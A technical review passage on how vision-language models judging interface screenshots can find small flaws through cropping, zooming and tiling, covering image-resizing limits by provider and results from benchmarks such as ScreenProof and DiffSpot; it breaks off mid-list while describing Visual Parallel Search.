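# Zooming, cropping and tiling to find small flaws in interface screenshots

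## How a model sees a screenshot, and what cropping changes

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers use these models as judges of interfaces. The judge receives a screenshot of a web page or an app and either lists the faults it finds or scores the page. The need for such checks has grown because models now also write interface code, and *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generated page usually has no reference image to compare it with. A judge that looks only once at a long page often misses faults a few pixels in size.

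One proposed remedy is for software to cut a rectangle out of the screenshot (a crop) and give it to the model as a separate image after the first view. Zooming means cropping a chosen region and showing it at a larger scale than in the first view. A tile is one cell of a fixed grid that covers the whole screenshot, and the whole-page view is the complete screenshot in one image.

### Small flaws and page-level flaws

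A small flaw is visible within one element or its immediate surroundings, such as two letters touching in a button label, or a label that runs past the edge of its card and loses its last word. Finding a page-level flaw requires comparing distant parts of the page, so a crop of a single label can't reveal it. For example, the space above one section might measure 64 pixels where every other section has 96, or two sections might be in the wrong order.

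Sun and colleagues built a test set of phone screenshots by writing faults into the code of clean pages. It includes both local flaws, such as touching letters, and page-level flaws, such as reordered sections. One fault type can be either, depending on the page's layout. A button's corner radius drops from 28 pixels to 9 while the page's cards keep 28. A 9-pixel corner isn't wrong in itself, so the fault shows only when the button is compared with a card. A modest crop contains both if they are next to each other, but if the nearest card is 3,000 pixels further down, the flaw is page-level and a tight crop hides it.

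### From pixels to visual tokens

An image encoder cuts a screenshot into square blocks and turns each block into a list of numbers, called a visual token, which goes into the model's input alongside the text tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, one token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, with each division rounded up. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 × 32 pixels for its recent models and calls them patches. These blocks are large relative to the details of an interface, since one has room for four or five characters of 12-pixel text.

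Providers reduce large images first because every token adds computation and takes up room in the model's input. Older models had a stricter limit. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*, blamed many missed details on encoders trained on images of only 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels; software often shrank later pictures to a similar size, whatever they contained. AnyRes loosened this limit. *ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a method that cuts the image into several blocks of equal area, encodes each one separately and adds an encoding of the whole image. A model that uses AnyRes therefore receives both tiles and a whole-page view before anyone asks for a crop.

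In late 2026, the limits differ by provider and setting. For Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic allows a long edge of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 visual tokens per image. For its other models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic scales down an image that exceeds either limit to the largest size that meets both, keeping its proportions. Its *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule, with code. The token limit determines the final size of nearly all photographs and screenshots, but the edge limit determines the size of elongated images, such as full-page screenshots of long web pages.

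OpenAI lets the developer choose a level of detail. At its default level, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size up to 65,535 pixels a side, but OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image, which needs 35,344 patches and fails on GPT-5.6 at "original" detail. The "high" level reduces it to 2,500 patches. By default, GPT-5.4 uses its "high" sizing, which caps the long edge at 2,048 pixels, while GPT-5.5 uses its "original" sizing, which caps it at 6,000. A developer who changes only the model's name can therefore send the same page at full scale or at a third of it.

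Google sets a token budget for each image instead of a pixel limit. For the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, *Media resolution* lists approximate budgets of 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image, with 1,120 as the default and 2,240 for uses such as operating a computer. Developers who run Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, choose a budget between 70 and 1,120 tokens, and according to *Vision understanding*, that choice determines how much the image shrinks.

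### The arithmetic of a long page

If a model accepts at most 2,000 pixels on the long edge, a web page of 1,440 × 6,000 pixels is scaled down to one third, or 480 × 2,000. Text 12 pixels high becomes 4 pixels high. A legible "e" needs at least five rows, three for its strokes and two for the gaps, so it can no longer be read. A 2-pixel misalignment becomes two thirds of a pixel and shows at best as a slightly different shade along one edge. The mildest touching-letter faults of Sun and colleagues tighten the spacing by 0.08 of the font size, which is just under one pixel in 12-pixel text and about a third of a pixel after the reduction.

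Four tiles of 1,440 × 1,500 pixels cover the same page. Each fits under the 2,000-pixel limit without being scaled down, so its text is 12 pixels high again. A phone screenshot of 720 × 1,600 pixels also fits at full scale, so cropping it recovers no detail.

Real limits give a more varied picture. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI lead to these sizes for the three images:

| Model and setting | Page, 1,440 × 6,000 | 12-pixel text on that page | Tile, 1,440 × 1,500 | Phone, 720 × 1,600 |
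|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 618 × 2,576 | 5.2 pixels | full size | full size |
| Other Claude models | 376 × 1,568 | 3.1 pixels | 1,075 × 1,120 | 706 × 1,568 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | full size | 12 pixels | full size | full size |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 768 × 3,200 | 6.4 pixels | full size | full size |
| GPT-5.5, "high" | 492 × 2,048 | 4.1 pixels | full size | full size |

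On the newer Claude models, the reduced page uses 2,116 of the 4,784 tokens available. It loses detail because of its shape rather than its area, and squarer tiles use more of the limit, at 2,808 tokens each. GPT-6 Astra at its default level receives the whole page at full resolution, as 8,460 patches. If it misses two touching letters, the cause has to be something other than the reduction, because every pixel of those letters was in its input.

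We can make only a rougher comparison for Gemini. At 1,120 tokens per image, each token covers on average about 7,700 pixels of the long page (a square of 88 by 88), about 1,900 pixels of a tile, and about 1,000 pixels of the phone screenshot.

### What a crop can change

The most obvious benefit of cropping is restoring pixels lost in the reduction. The software must cut the crop from the original file, since cropping the reduced copy only enlarges the blur. The judge gives the region's coordinates in the image it received, so the software must first convert them to the original's. For example, a box 500 pixels from the top of the 480 × 2,000 copy lies 1,500 pixels from the top of the original. The returned crop (the image a model receives after it calls a crop or zoom tool) must also fit the size limits. Anthropic's service normally shrinks oversized images, but it rejects oversized screenshots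 and zoom images returned through its computer-use and browser-use tools, so the developer's software must shrink those first.

If a model misses small flaws only because the screenshot was shrunk, a larger initial view may solve the problem without a crop. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends raising the detail setting first when a model reads most of a page correctly but keeps missing small fields, because such fields tend to degrade first.

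A crop can also spread a small detail over more tokens. At full scale, a 16 × 16 pixel icon can fit inside a single Claude token, mixed with whatever surrounds it. Enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels, it extends over at least nine. Enlarging an image that was never downscaled adds no information, since every new pixel is a blend of old ones. It may still help the encoder, which compresses each block of pixels into one list of numbers and now has several blocks to represent a detail such as a narrow gap between two letters. OpenAI advises developers to enlarge small text for readability.

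Cropping alone does not achieve this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI enlarges an image that already fits, and a 200 × 200 crop at its original scale uses 64 Claude tokens, the same density as in an unreduced screenshot. Anthropic also warns of mistakes on images under 200 pixels, so a tight crop of one icon could give worse results than the full screenshot unless software enlarges it first.

Cropping also removes everything outside the rectangle. This can reduce distraction, since a page may hold two hundred elements and a crop of one card only five, which leaves the model fewer things to describe and confuse. If a model takes the 720 × 1,600 phone screenshot at full size, the only benefits of cropping it are this reduction and the finer spread over tokens. But cropping also removes context, and Anthropic cautions against cropping out key context merely to make text larger. A button's wrong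 corner radius, for example, is evident only by comparison with the surrounding interface.

Experiments can easily conflate these effects. In *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) cropped 8K photographs (nearly 8,000 pixels wide) to several sizes around the objects a question was about, then put the question to four models. As the images grew, accuracy fell and the models became less certain of their next word. Wang and colleagues attribute this to detail lost in downsampling, which is very plausible for models that reduce an image to 336 × 336 pixels. But the larger images also contained more unrelated scenery, and the object took up a smaller share of the tokens, so a test of this design can't show which effect produced a gain from cropping.

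### Ways of looking again

In a single zoom, the judge or a fixed rule picks one region, and the judge answers after seeing it enlarged. In repeated zoom, the judge decides after each crop whether to look elsewhere or stop. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. At each turn the model writes some reasoning, then either names a region in the original image or an earlier crop, or gives its final answer. All earlier crops and remarks remain in the input, which can worsen the results. When He and colleagues removed irrelevant content from this history, results on three parts of a visual search test improved by 5.56%, 2.24% and 5.66%.

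With fixed tiles, software divides the screenshot into a grid and the judge reads every cell, so it does not have to choose where to look. Wu and Xie set this approach aside as brute force, too inefficient for very high-resolution images, but a web page split into four tiles takes far less work than the aerial photographs others tile. A more serious objection for interfaces is that a grid cuts through elements. Wang and colleagues found that dividing images into many patches broke objects apart and led models to report objects that were not there. A judge that sees only one tile of a screenshot cannot tell whether the page clipped a card or the tile border cut it.

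Neighbouring tiles can overlap so that they share a strip of the page. An element on a tile's border then appears whole in at least one tile if it is no taller than the strip. Four tiles of 1,440 × 1,650 pixels with overlaps of 200 pixels cover the 6,000-pixel page exactly. But a fault inside a strip can turn up twice, so the software has to merge the duplicates.

Matched crops are the same rectangle cut from two images, such as a design and the finished page, or a page before and after a repair. The judge can then compare two small pictures directly. This requires a second image and a stable layout. If one extra line of text pushes everything below it down by 20 pixels, matched crops from that part of the page no longer show the same content. With any of these strategies, the whole-page view can stay in the input alongside the crops, but this uses more tokens.

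### Measuring what a judge finds

Recall is the share of real faults that the judge finds, and precision is the share of reported faults that are real. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, and it is low when either is low. Suppose a set of pages contains 10 faults and a judge reports 8, of which 4 are real. Then recall is 0.4, precision is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.44.

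In tests that ask for a location, a report counts only if it points to the right place. Box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. Sun and colleagues match reports to faults one to one and require an overlap of at least 0.5, which is strict for small elements. If the faulty element is a 16 × 16 pixel icon and the judge reports a box of the right size but 6 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 160 of the 352 pixels they cover. The overlap is only 0.45, so the fault counts as missed and the report counts as wrong. In a screenshot reduced to one-third scale, an error of just 2 pixels is equivalent to those 6 pixels at full size. Shrinking a screenshot therefore makes faults harder to locate as well as to detect, and a crop can help with both if the software converts the coordinates back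 correctly.

A false alarm is a fault reported on a page that has none. When every page in a test has a fault, precision gives little idea of how often false alarms happen, because there are no clean pages to flag. Sun and colleagues therefore also measure the share of clean pages that a judge flags. They add harder pages on which all similar elements change in the same way, for instance with equally wide letter spacing throughout. These pages look unusual but are consistent, so the correct answer is to report nothing.

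### V*, ZoomEye and o3

Models that crop images as they work go back to guided visual search, which Wu and Xie presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. Their system first tries to answer a question from the whole image. If the image isn't clear enough, the system lists the objects it still needs to find, and a search model tries to locate each one. If the search model can't locate an object directly, it produces a heat map of likely regions and searches there, guided by general knowledge of where such objects tend to be. The answering model then receives the crops, their coordinates and the original image.

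The method came with a test, V* Bench, usually shortened to V*. It has 191 questions on photographs that average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. Some are about an attribute of a small object, such as its colour, and others are about the position of one object relative to another. HR-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, uses higher-resolution images. It has 200 images at 8K, with 100 questions on the attributes of single objects and 100 on relative positions, and a 4K version that crops the same images around the relevant objects. The questions are multiple choice, and each model answers every question several times with the options rotated, so that a bias towards one answer position does not distort the score. In 2024, people answered 87% of the questions correctly and the best model answered 63% correctly.

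ZoomEye, also from 2024, added repeated zooming without any training. Shen and colleagues treat the image as a tree whose root is the whole picture. Each part splits into quarters until the pieces are small enough for the encoder. For each piece, the model answers yes or no to whether the object is there and whether further zooming might reveal it. The probabilities of those answers decide which piece comes next, and the search can back out of a region if it doesn't find the object there. The search stops when the model is confident enough that it can answer the original question.

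On V*, this raised the small open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 48.7% to 83.3%. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, the same model, given the crop alone, rose from 33.0% to 65.5% on single objects but only from 31.3% to 36.0% on relations between objects. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which received the whole image along with the crop, gained 4.3 points on single objects and 6.8 on relations. The two models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but the results are consistent with the concern that a crop alone works poorly for comparisons across a page.

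Cropping during reasoning became widely known on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. These models crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning, without a separate search model. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), this approach largely solved the V* test, scoring 95.7%. OpenAI also listed weaknesses that matter for a judge: needless repeated crops, basic errors of perception even after a correct crop, and different results on different attempts. It has since deprecated both models. In January 2026, Google released a version for Gemini 3 Flash, which writes code to zoom in and inspect images. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* reports a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks.

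V* and HR-Bench are still in use, and results on them show that choosing the right region remains hard. *Learning Where to Look* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, examined the wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with a zoom tool, gave on V*. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly, and about 74% of its failures came mainly from looking at a region that did not contain the evidence.

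That model at least had a specific target, because the questions in both tests are about particular objects. A question like "is there a dog in this part?" can guide a search, whereas "is there a flaw in this part?" applies equally to every part of a page. For questions about all instances of something, ZoomEye searches the whole tree to a fixed depth without stopping early, and looking for any flaw on a page is closer to that case. The tests also use photographs, and every question has a correct answer, so a model that invents faults on clean pages could still score perfectly on both.

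## ScreenProof and DiffSpot: what judges miss in a single look

Two test sets from 2026 measure how well models find small flaws when they look only once. Sun and colleagues built ScreenProof, in which a judge receives one phone screenshot and draws a box around every flaw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSpot*, showed models a web page before and after a small change and asked what was different. Both groups made the flaws by editing page code, so they know exactly what changed and where. A zooming method has to improve on these baseline results.

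### Faults written into page code

ScreenProof's software starts with a clean HTML page, changes one thing in its code and renders it again. The browser supplies the exact rectangle that the changed element occupies, which becomes the correct answer. If the change isn't visible on the first screen, the software discards the changed page. The judge sees only a screenshot of the changed page.

Editing code leaves no pasted edge for a judge to notice instead of the fault, as editing pixels can. When the software replaces a tab bar with one from another phone maker's design system, the browser lays out the new bar like any other part of the page.

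The faults fall into three families:

- General faults are wrong in any design. Examples are text that runs off the screen, overlapping cards, a missing image and a button too small to tap.
- Local style faults make one element unlike the rest of its page. The software changes its colour, surface material, corner radius or icon, or swaps in a component from another design system.
- Text layout faults affect one piece of text. Its letters touch, for instance, or a word breaks in the middle.

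The main test has 2,765 screenshots. Of these, 2,158 contain one general or local style fault each, and 607 are clean (120 real phone screenshots and 487 generated pages). A separate test covers text layout, with 367 faults, 75 clean pages and 71 hard negatives, which look unusual but are consistent.

One of the researchers checked the labels of 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrong, either because a page labeled clean had a fault or because a change was hidden or still looked fine. Excluding these items changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01, and the ranking stayed the same.

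### Results on the main test

Every judge received the whole screenshot and the same prompt, with no design to compare it with.

| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall, general faults | Recall, local style faults | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 0.37 | 35% | 38% | 41% | 18% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.31 | 22% | 49% | 49% | 62% | 82% |
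| gpt-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | 0.30 | 25% | 45% | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.26 | 22% | 40% | 26% | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.22 | 20% | 31% | 17% | 50% | 45% |
| ProofJudge | 0.48 | 62% | 59% | 25% | 2% | 9% |

The five commercial models missed at least half of the faults and flagged 18–62% of the clean real pages and 18–82% of the clean generated ones. Open models without special training did worse. The best of the nine that Sun and colleagues tried reached an F1 of 0.15, and four of the nine flagged nearly every clean page.

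The researchers built their own judge, ProofJudge, by training a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on 17,285 examples, 42% of which were clean pages. ProofJudge also estimates the probability that a page is clean, and the software keeps its findings only if that probability is below about 1.1%. Without this cut-off, ProofJudge's F1 is still 0.46, but it flags 25% of the clean real pages and 58% of the clean generated ones.

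ProofJudge's F1 is higher than Argon's because it draws fewer wrong boxes. Both have a recall of about 40%, weighted by the number of faults in each family. But the published percentages imply that Argon drew roughly 2,500 boxes to find about 860 faults, while ProofJudge drew about 1,400 to find about 850. Removing half of a judge's wrong boxes would therefore raise its F1 a good deal on this test, even if it found no more faults. This matters for zooming because a judge could use a crop to check a suspected fault as well as to look for new ones.

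The two judges also miss different faults. ProofJudge found 328 that Argon missed, most of them general, and together they found 55%. The combination had an F1 of 0.44 and flagged 20% of the clean real pages and 24% of the clean generated ones. ProofJudge costs about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, against $4.42 for Argon, so adding it raises the cost by about 1%. Tests of zooming methods should compare them with this kind of second opinion as well as with a single look.

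### Which faults judges find

Recall varies widely between types of fault. This table combines the main test and the text layout test:

| Fault | Number | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 50 | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Needless ellipsis | 72 | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Lines of a paragraph touch | 20 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
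| Corner radius unlike the rest | 86 | 53% | 47% | 66% | 41% |
| Colour unlike the rest | 179 | 50% | 40% | 65% | 41% |
| Surface material unlike the rest | 123 | 45% | 54% | 71% | 44% |
| Component from another design system | 662 | 43% | 30% | 48% | 20% |
| One word or character alone on the last line | 73 | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Letters touch | 66 | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| Foreign icon that visibly clashes | 19 | 26% | 21% | 32% | 16% |
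| Foreign icon that looks normal on the page | 43 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Zooming seems well suited to finding touching letters. At the mildest tightening of letter spacing, about one pixel per gap in 12-pixel text, Argon found 3% of the faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%.

But both models did almost as badly on a word left alone on the last line of a paragraph. That word is as large as the rest of the text, so a model that can read the paragraph would gain nothing from enlarging it. Either the models don't check how lines end, or they don't treat a lone word as a fault. A more specific prompt might help more than a crop.

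The colour faults also show that a small change isn't always hard to find. Typically, the changed control fills 2.6% of the screen and only 2.6% of the control's pixels change, usually in a thin accent. That is fewer than 800 pixels out of more than a million, yet Argon found half of these faults.

Claude Opus 5.5 found 73% of the touching letters, far more than any other judge. It also flagged 80% of the clean pages in the text layout test, so it may have found them by boxing many labels. However, a box counts only if it lands on the right label, so frequent flagging doesn't guarantee a high score. If Opus did detect the touching letters, the original screenshot held enough detail, and the other judges either detected less of it or had a higher threshold for reporting a fault. The number of boxes Opus drew per page would help decide between these explanations, but Sun and colleagues don't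 report it.

Foreign icons were the hardest type of fault for every judge. The commercial models found between 5% and 19% of the 188 icon faults. Three AI judges, including Argon, examined 62 of these faults and voted on whether the icon visibly clashed with its page. They decided that 19 did, for instance because the icon had a different line thickness, and that the other 43 looked normal. One of the 43 was a back arrow where the phone maker uses a chevron. Enlarging the screenshot doesn't reveal a fault like this, because only someone who knows the maker's conventions would notice it.

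The hard negatives suggest a risk in cropping. Argon wrongly flagged 56% of them, gpt-6.1-sol 68% and Opus 96%, compared with 13% for ProofJudge. On one page where every label had the same wide spacing, gpt-6.1-sol drew 11 boxes. These judges saw the whole page and could have compared the labels. A tight crop of one label hides the others, so it could well produce more of these false alarms.

### Lost pixels or a failed search

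Zooming can help a judge that either lacks the detail it needs or has it but overlooks it. Sun and colleagues did not give the judges crops in these tests, but several of their results bear on which problem is more common.

Shrinking probably didn't cause the misses. The researchers note that a screenshot of 720 × 1,600 pixels fits within the pixel limit of their own model, ProofJudge, so it loses no detail to resizing. They don't discuss whether the commercial judges shrink it, but recent Anthropic and OpenAI models also process an image of this size without shrinking it, and Google's default token budget covers it about as finely as OpenAI's patches do. An enlarged crop could still help by spreading a small detail over more tokens. On a long web page, shrinking would also remove detail, adding to the misses seen in this test.

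Results from an early version of ProofJudge hint more directly that size is not decisive. It found 15 of 24 changed corner radii on one set of pages and only 1 of 24 on another. In both sets, most of the changed elements were buttons and the typical change was 13–15 pixels. Most of the local faults in the easier set came from a media player with large round buttons, where an odd corner stands out. The fault's surroundings seem to have mattered more than the number of pixels it covered.

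Earlier training had shrunk each page by 7% per side. When the researchers trained a later version on full-size pages, recall for corner radii rose from 4% to 50%. This gain can't be attributed to the extra pixels, because the researchers also made local faults half of the faulty training examples and rewarded the model for each one it found, and the new version flagged 90% of the clean generated pages.

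In another experiment, the researchers marked a defect with a red box and asked models what was wrong there. Five commercial models answered between 41 and 59 of the 70 questions correctly, while guessing would have given about 12. Argon did best, with 59. Assuming it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 81% of the answers, twice its recall on unmarked pages.

A red box adds no detail, so this gap suggests that models can recognise many faults from the original pixels once the location is marked. But the box also reveals that a fault exists, and the question limits the possible answers. A judge that picks its own crop has neither advantage. The 70 marked defects were also separate from the faults in the main test, so the difference between 81% and 40% is only a rough guide to what better search could achieve.

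More thinking time didn't clearly help. On 138 pages, gpt-6.1-sol scored an F1 between 0.19 and 0.24 at five levels of effort, although the highest level took 70 seconds per page and the lowest 14. Argon scored 0.24 at low effort and 0.22 at high effort. Its two runs at the default level scored 0.33 and 0.25, so chance alone can change the score by more than most of the differences between levels. Longer reasoning adds text to the model's input but no new visual tokens. Zooming does add them, so these results are little evidence of whether zooming helps.

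The work on icons comes closest to testing crops. The researchers used crops of the page to label the 62 icon faults and mixed in 20 unchanged icons as a check. By majority vote, the three AI judges recognised 19 clashing icons and called none of the 20 unchanged icons wrong. Given the whole screenshot and no hint, Argon had boxed only 5 of the same 19. This is encouraging for crops, but the judges only had to assess an icon that someone else had already picked. The comparison also favours crops because it includes only the faulty icons that the vote caught.

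These results suggest that search and judgement are the more likely cause of most misses on phone screenshots. The main exception is touching letters, where the difference is only about a pixel wide. If this is right, a zoom tool helps more by making a judge inspect places it would otherwise skip than by enlarging details.

### Repair with the page's code

A model may not need to zoom where the page's code is available. Sun and colleagues gave gpt-6.1-sol the HTML and the screenshot of 85 pages, each with one element whose corner radius, colour or material differed from the others. They also gave it 40 clean pages. With no hint about where to look, the model repaired 95% of the faults. On the main test, where it had only the screenshot, it found 40% to 54% of these three types of fault.

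In code, a corner radius is a number that the model can compare with other numbers, so an odd value is much easier to spot. The test may exaggerate this advantage, because an artificial rule in a stylesheet can stand out more than an inconsistency that a page generator writes itself. The researchers had already discarded a first run because the form of the inserted code revealed the fault.

The same experiment shows what a wrong report can cost:

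| Hint to the repair model | Faults repaired | Clean pages altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault and its location | 95% | 0% |
| Findings from Gemini 4 Argon | 55% | 15% |
| Findings from ProofJudge | 25% | 0% |

When the repair model received a judge's findings, it was told to fix only the reported problems that were real and to leave everything else alone. When Argon pointed to the wrong element, those instructions kept the repair model away from the true fault, and the repair rate was 40 points lower than with no hint. ProofJudge did little harm, but it reported so few of these subtle faults that most stayed on the page.

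A judge can also act as a filter that decides which pages go to repair, without saying what is wrong with them. Argon sent 56% of the pages, and the repair model fixed 72% of the faults. ProofJudge sent 22% of the pages, and the repair model fixed 28% of the faults. A filter only has to detect that a page has a fault, so badly placed boxes affect it less. Zooming would have to locate faults more accurately, as well as find more of them, to help a repair model that follows the findings closely.

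### Android screenshots with display faults

All the faulty pages in the main test are artificial. As a check on real apps, Sun and colleagues used 600 Android screenshots from the OwlEye project. Half of them had a display fault, such as a missing image, overlapping text or a blurred area. *Owl Eyes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector for such faults, an ordinary image-recognition network trained for this one task. It reached 85% precision and 84% recall on the paper's own, larger test.

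The commercial judges missed few of the faulty screenshots here, but they raised many false alarms. Argon recognised 96% of the faulty screenshots and flagged 28% of the normal ones. The other three recognised 99% or 100% of the faulty screenshots and flagged between 53% and 64% of the normal ones. Argon's F1 was 0.86, against 0.72 for ProofJudge and 0.67 for a judge that flags everything.

This test is easier because a judge only had to say whether the screenshot had a fault, not locate it, and because most of these faults cover a large area. The results show that a single look is enough to catch a missing picture or text printed over other text, but they provide little evidence about whether it would catch a one-pixel gap.

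The Android results support using the artificial pages to measure false alarms. Ranking 21 judges and variants by the share of clean real pages they flagged gave nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation for F1 was only 0.58, so a judge's ability to find artificial faults is a weaker guide to its performance on real ones.

### One changed property at a time

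Zhang and colleagues let models compare two versions of the same page, so the models didn't have to decide whether something looked wrong. They collected web pages from a wide range of sites, had a language model rebuild each one as self-contained HTML, and changed a single property in its CSS, the code that sets a page's appearance. The 13 properties they used included letter spacing, font weight, opacity, corner rounding and element position.

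Each property has three levels of difficulty, which depend only on the size of the change. For letter spacing, an easy change is 0.20 of the font size, a medium one 0.12 and a hard one 0.06. In 16-pixel text, these amount to about 3, 2 and 1 pixels per gap.

A code change may have no visible effect because another rule overrides it, or it may lengthen a line of text and push down everything below. To exclude both cases, the software gets the target element's rectangle from the browser and compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel. It keeps a pair only if something changed inside the rectangle and nothing changed outside it. The test therefore contains only local differences and no page-level flaws.

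The final set has 4,400 pairs. Of these, 3,900 have one change, with 100 pairs for each property at each level, and the other 500 are identical screenshots. The models saw both images at their original size of 1,280 × 800 pixels and had to list every difference in words. A language model then checked each list against the true change. Three human reviewers looked at 477 of its decisions, and the majority agreed with 97.1% of them.

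Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, all older than the commercial judges in ScreenProof's main test. These four include the two with the highest recall:

| Model | Recall, easy | Recall, medium | Recall, hard | Recall, all | Identical pairs with a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
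| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |

Even the best model missed about three in five changes, and every model found fewer than 23% of the hard ones. If anything, these figures overstate how well the models did, because a model that named the true change got full credit even if it also listed differences that didn't exist.

In DiffSpot, the leading commercial models rarely reported differences between identical screenshots, whereas newer models flagged 18–82% of ScreenProof's clean pages. The two tests used different models, pages and prompts, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models not to guess. But a second image also lets a model check a suspected flaw, which favours using matched crops wherever a design or an earlier version of the page exists.

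Reasoning before answering raised the share of changes found by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 5.1% to 19.3%, but the 30-billion-parameter version barely improved, from 9.3% to 9.7%. The larger model's gain is consistent with the ScreenProof results, where thinking effort made little difference, because those tests only varied how long models reasoned when they already did so by default.

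### Does a larger change help?

Recall depended heavily on which property had changed. The best results were 87.0% for the alignment of items in a row, 70.3% for changed text and 58.3% for opacity, but no model exceeded 26.7% for the direction of a colour gradient. The median model found 13.3% of the changes in corner rounding and 4.0% of those in line height. The subject of the website mattered much less, with average recall ranging from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolio sites.

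Zhang and colleagues then compared the average number of changed pixels for each property with its average recall across the models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.08). Models often find changed text even though it alters few pixels, probably because they can read it. They usually miss a change in gradient direction, which alters many pixels.

Within a single property, larger changes are clearly easier to find, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall drops from 60.5% at the easy level to 22.7% at the hard level. The correlation doesn't contradict this, because it compares different properties with one another. It also rests on only 13 points, one per property, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

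Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the change but not the scale of the picture, so their results don't show whether zooming makes hard changes easier to spot. Enlarging a hard letter-spacing change by a factor of 3.3 makes it as wide in pixels as an easy one, which should help if models respond to that width. But the letters grow by the same factor, so the spacing stays at 0.06 of the font size. If models judge the gap in proportion to the letters, the change will look as slight as before.

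How much enlargement helps probably also depends on the property. Enlargement makes a gap or a misalignment wider, but a faint colour change stays just as faint, even though it covers more visual tokens in a crop. A tight crop could even make a gradient's direction harder to see, because the direction is clearest when the whole element is in view.

### Screens from Chinese apps

*UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screens from commercial apps. Its dataset has 4,759 pages in Chinese, with faults marked by design experts. The average F1 across models was 20.36% for text that overflows its container and 31.21% for overlapping containers. The paper describes performance on this kind of fault as near random. For contradictory text across several screens, such as a price that changes between two steps of a purchase, the average was 10.61%.

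The screens come from 11 apps, including Douyin and Meituan, on phones, tablets and folding devices. According to the *UI-Lens* supplement, some faults occurred naturally and designers made others by hand. For example, to create a needless ellipsis, a designer covers part of a label with a patch of the background colour and types three dots over it in a matching font. Unlike ScreenProof's method, this could leave traces in the image, although the designers took care to match every detail.

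The models also had more help than in ScreenProof. For each type of fault on a single screen, they received a separate prompt with a definition, a list of exceptions and steps to follow. They only had to say whether that fault was present, and the scoring ignored the location they gave. Low scores even with this help suggest that a more specific prompt alone doesn't solve the problem, at least for the models in this test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the strongest of them.

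An F1 of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the fault is. A judge that flagged every screen would score 20% if about 11% of the screens had the fault, and 67% if half of them did, as in the Android test. The gap between the *UI-Lens* scores and Argon's 0.86 on Android screenshots therefore doesn't measure how much harder the Chinese screens are.

Resizing may also have had a larger effect here. An iPhone 16 Pro Max, one of the devices in the set, takes screenshots of 1,320 × 2,868 pixels, more than three times the area of ScreenProof's pictures. Models with tighter image limits would have shrunk these screenshots, so crops from the original files might recover detail.

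The experts' definitions limit how closely a judge should look. The *UI-Lens* guidelines exclude visually insignificant clipping and instruct the models to ignore slight blur at the edges of text. An enlarged crop makes these blemishes more prominent. A judge that zooms in would need to account for the flaw's size at normal scale, or it would report faults that the experts chose to disregard.

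## Visual Parallel Search: reading every tile, then zooming

If a judge misses small flaws because it never looks in the right place, software can make it look everywhere. *Visual Parallel Search* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for questions about large photographs. The system cuts the photograph into tiles and gives each tile to a separate reader, and a main model uses the readers' reports to decide where to zoom. In most of the paper's tests, it beat a system that could only zoom, and the margins were widest for small models.

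### From the first view to the answer

The main model and the readers are vision-language models, and in most of the experiments they are the same model with different instructions. A search runs as follows:

1. The main model receives the question and a reduced copy of the whole image. It can answer straight away, call a grid tool or call a zoom tool.
2. If it calls the grid tool, it chooses a number from 3 to 8. Software cuts the image into that many rows and columns, which makes between 9 and 64 tiles.
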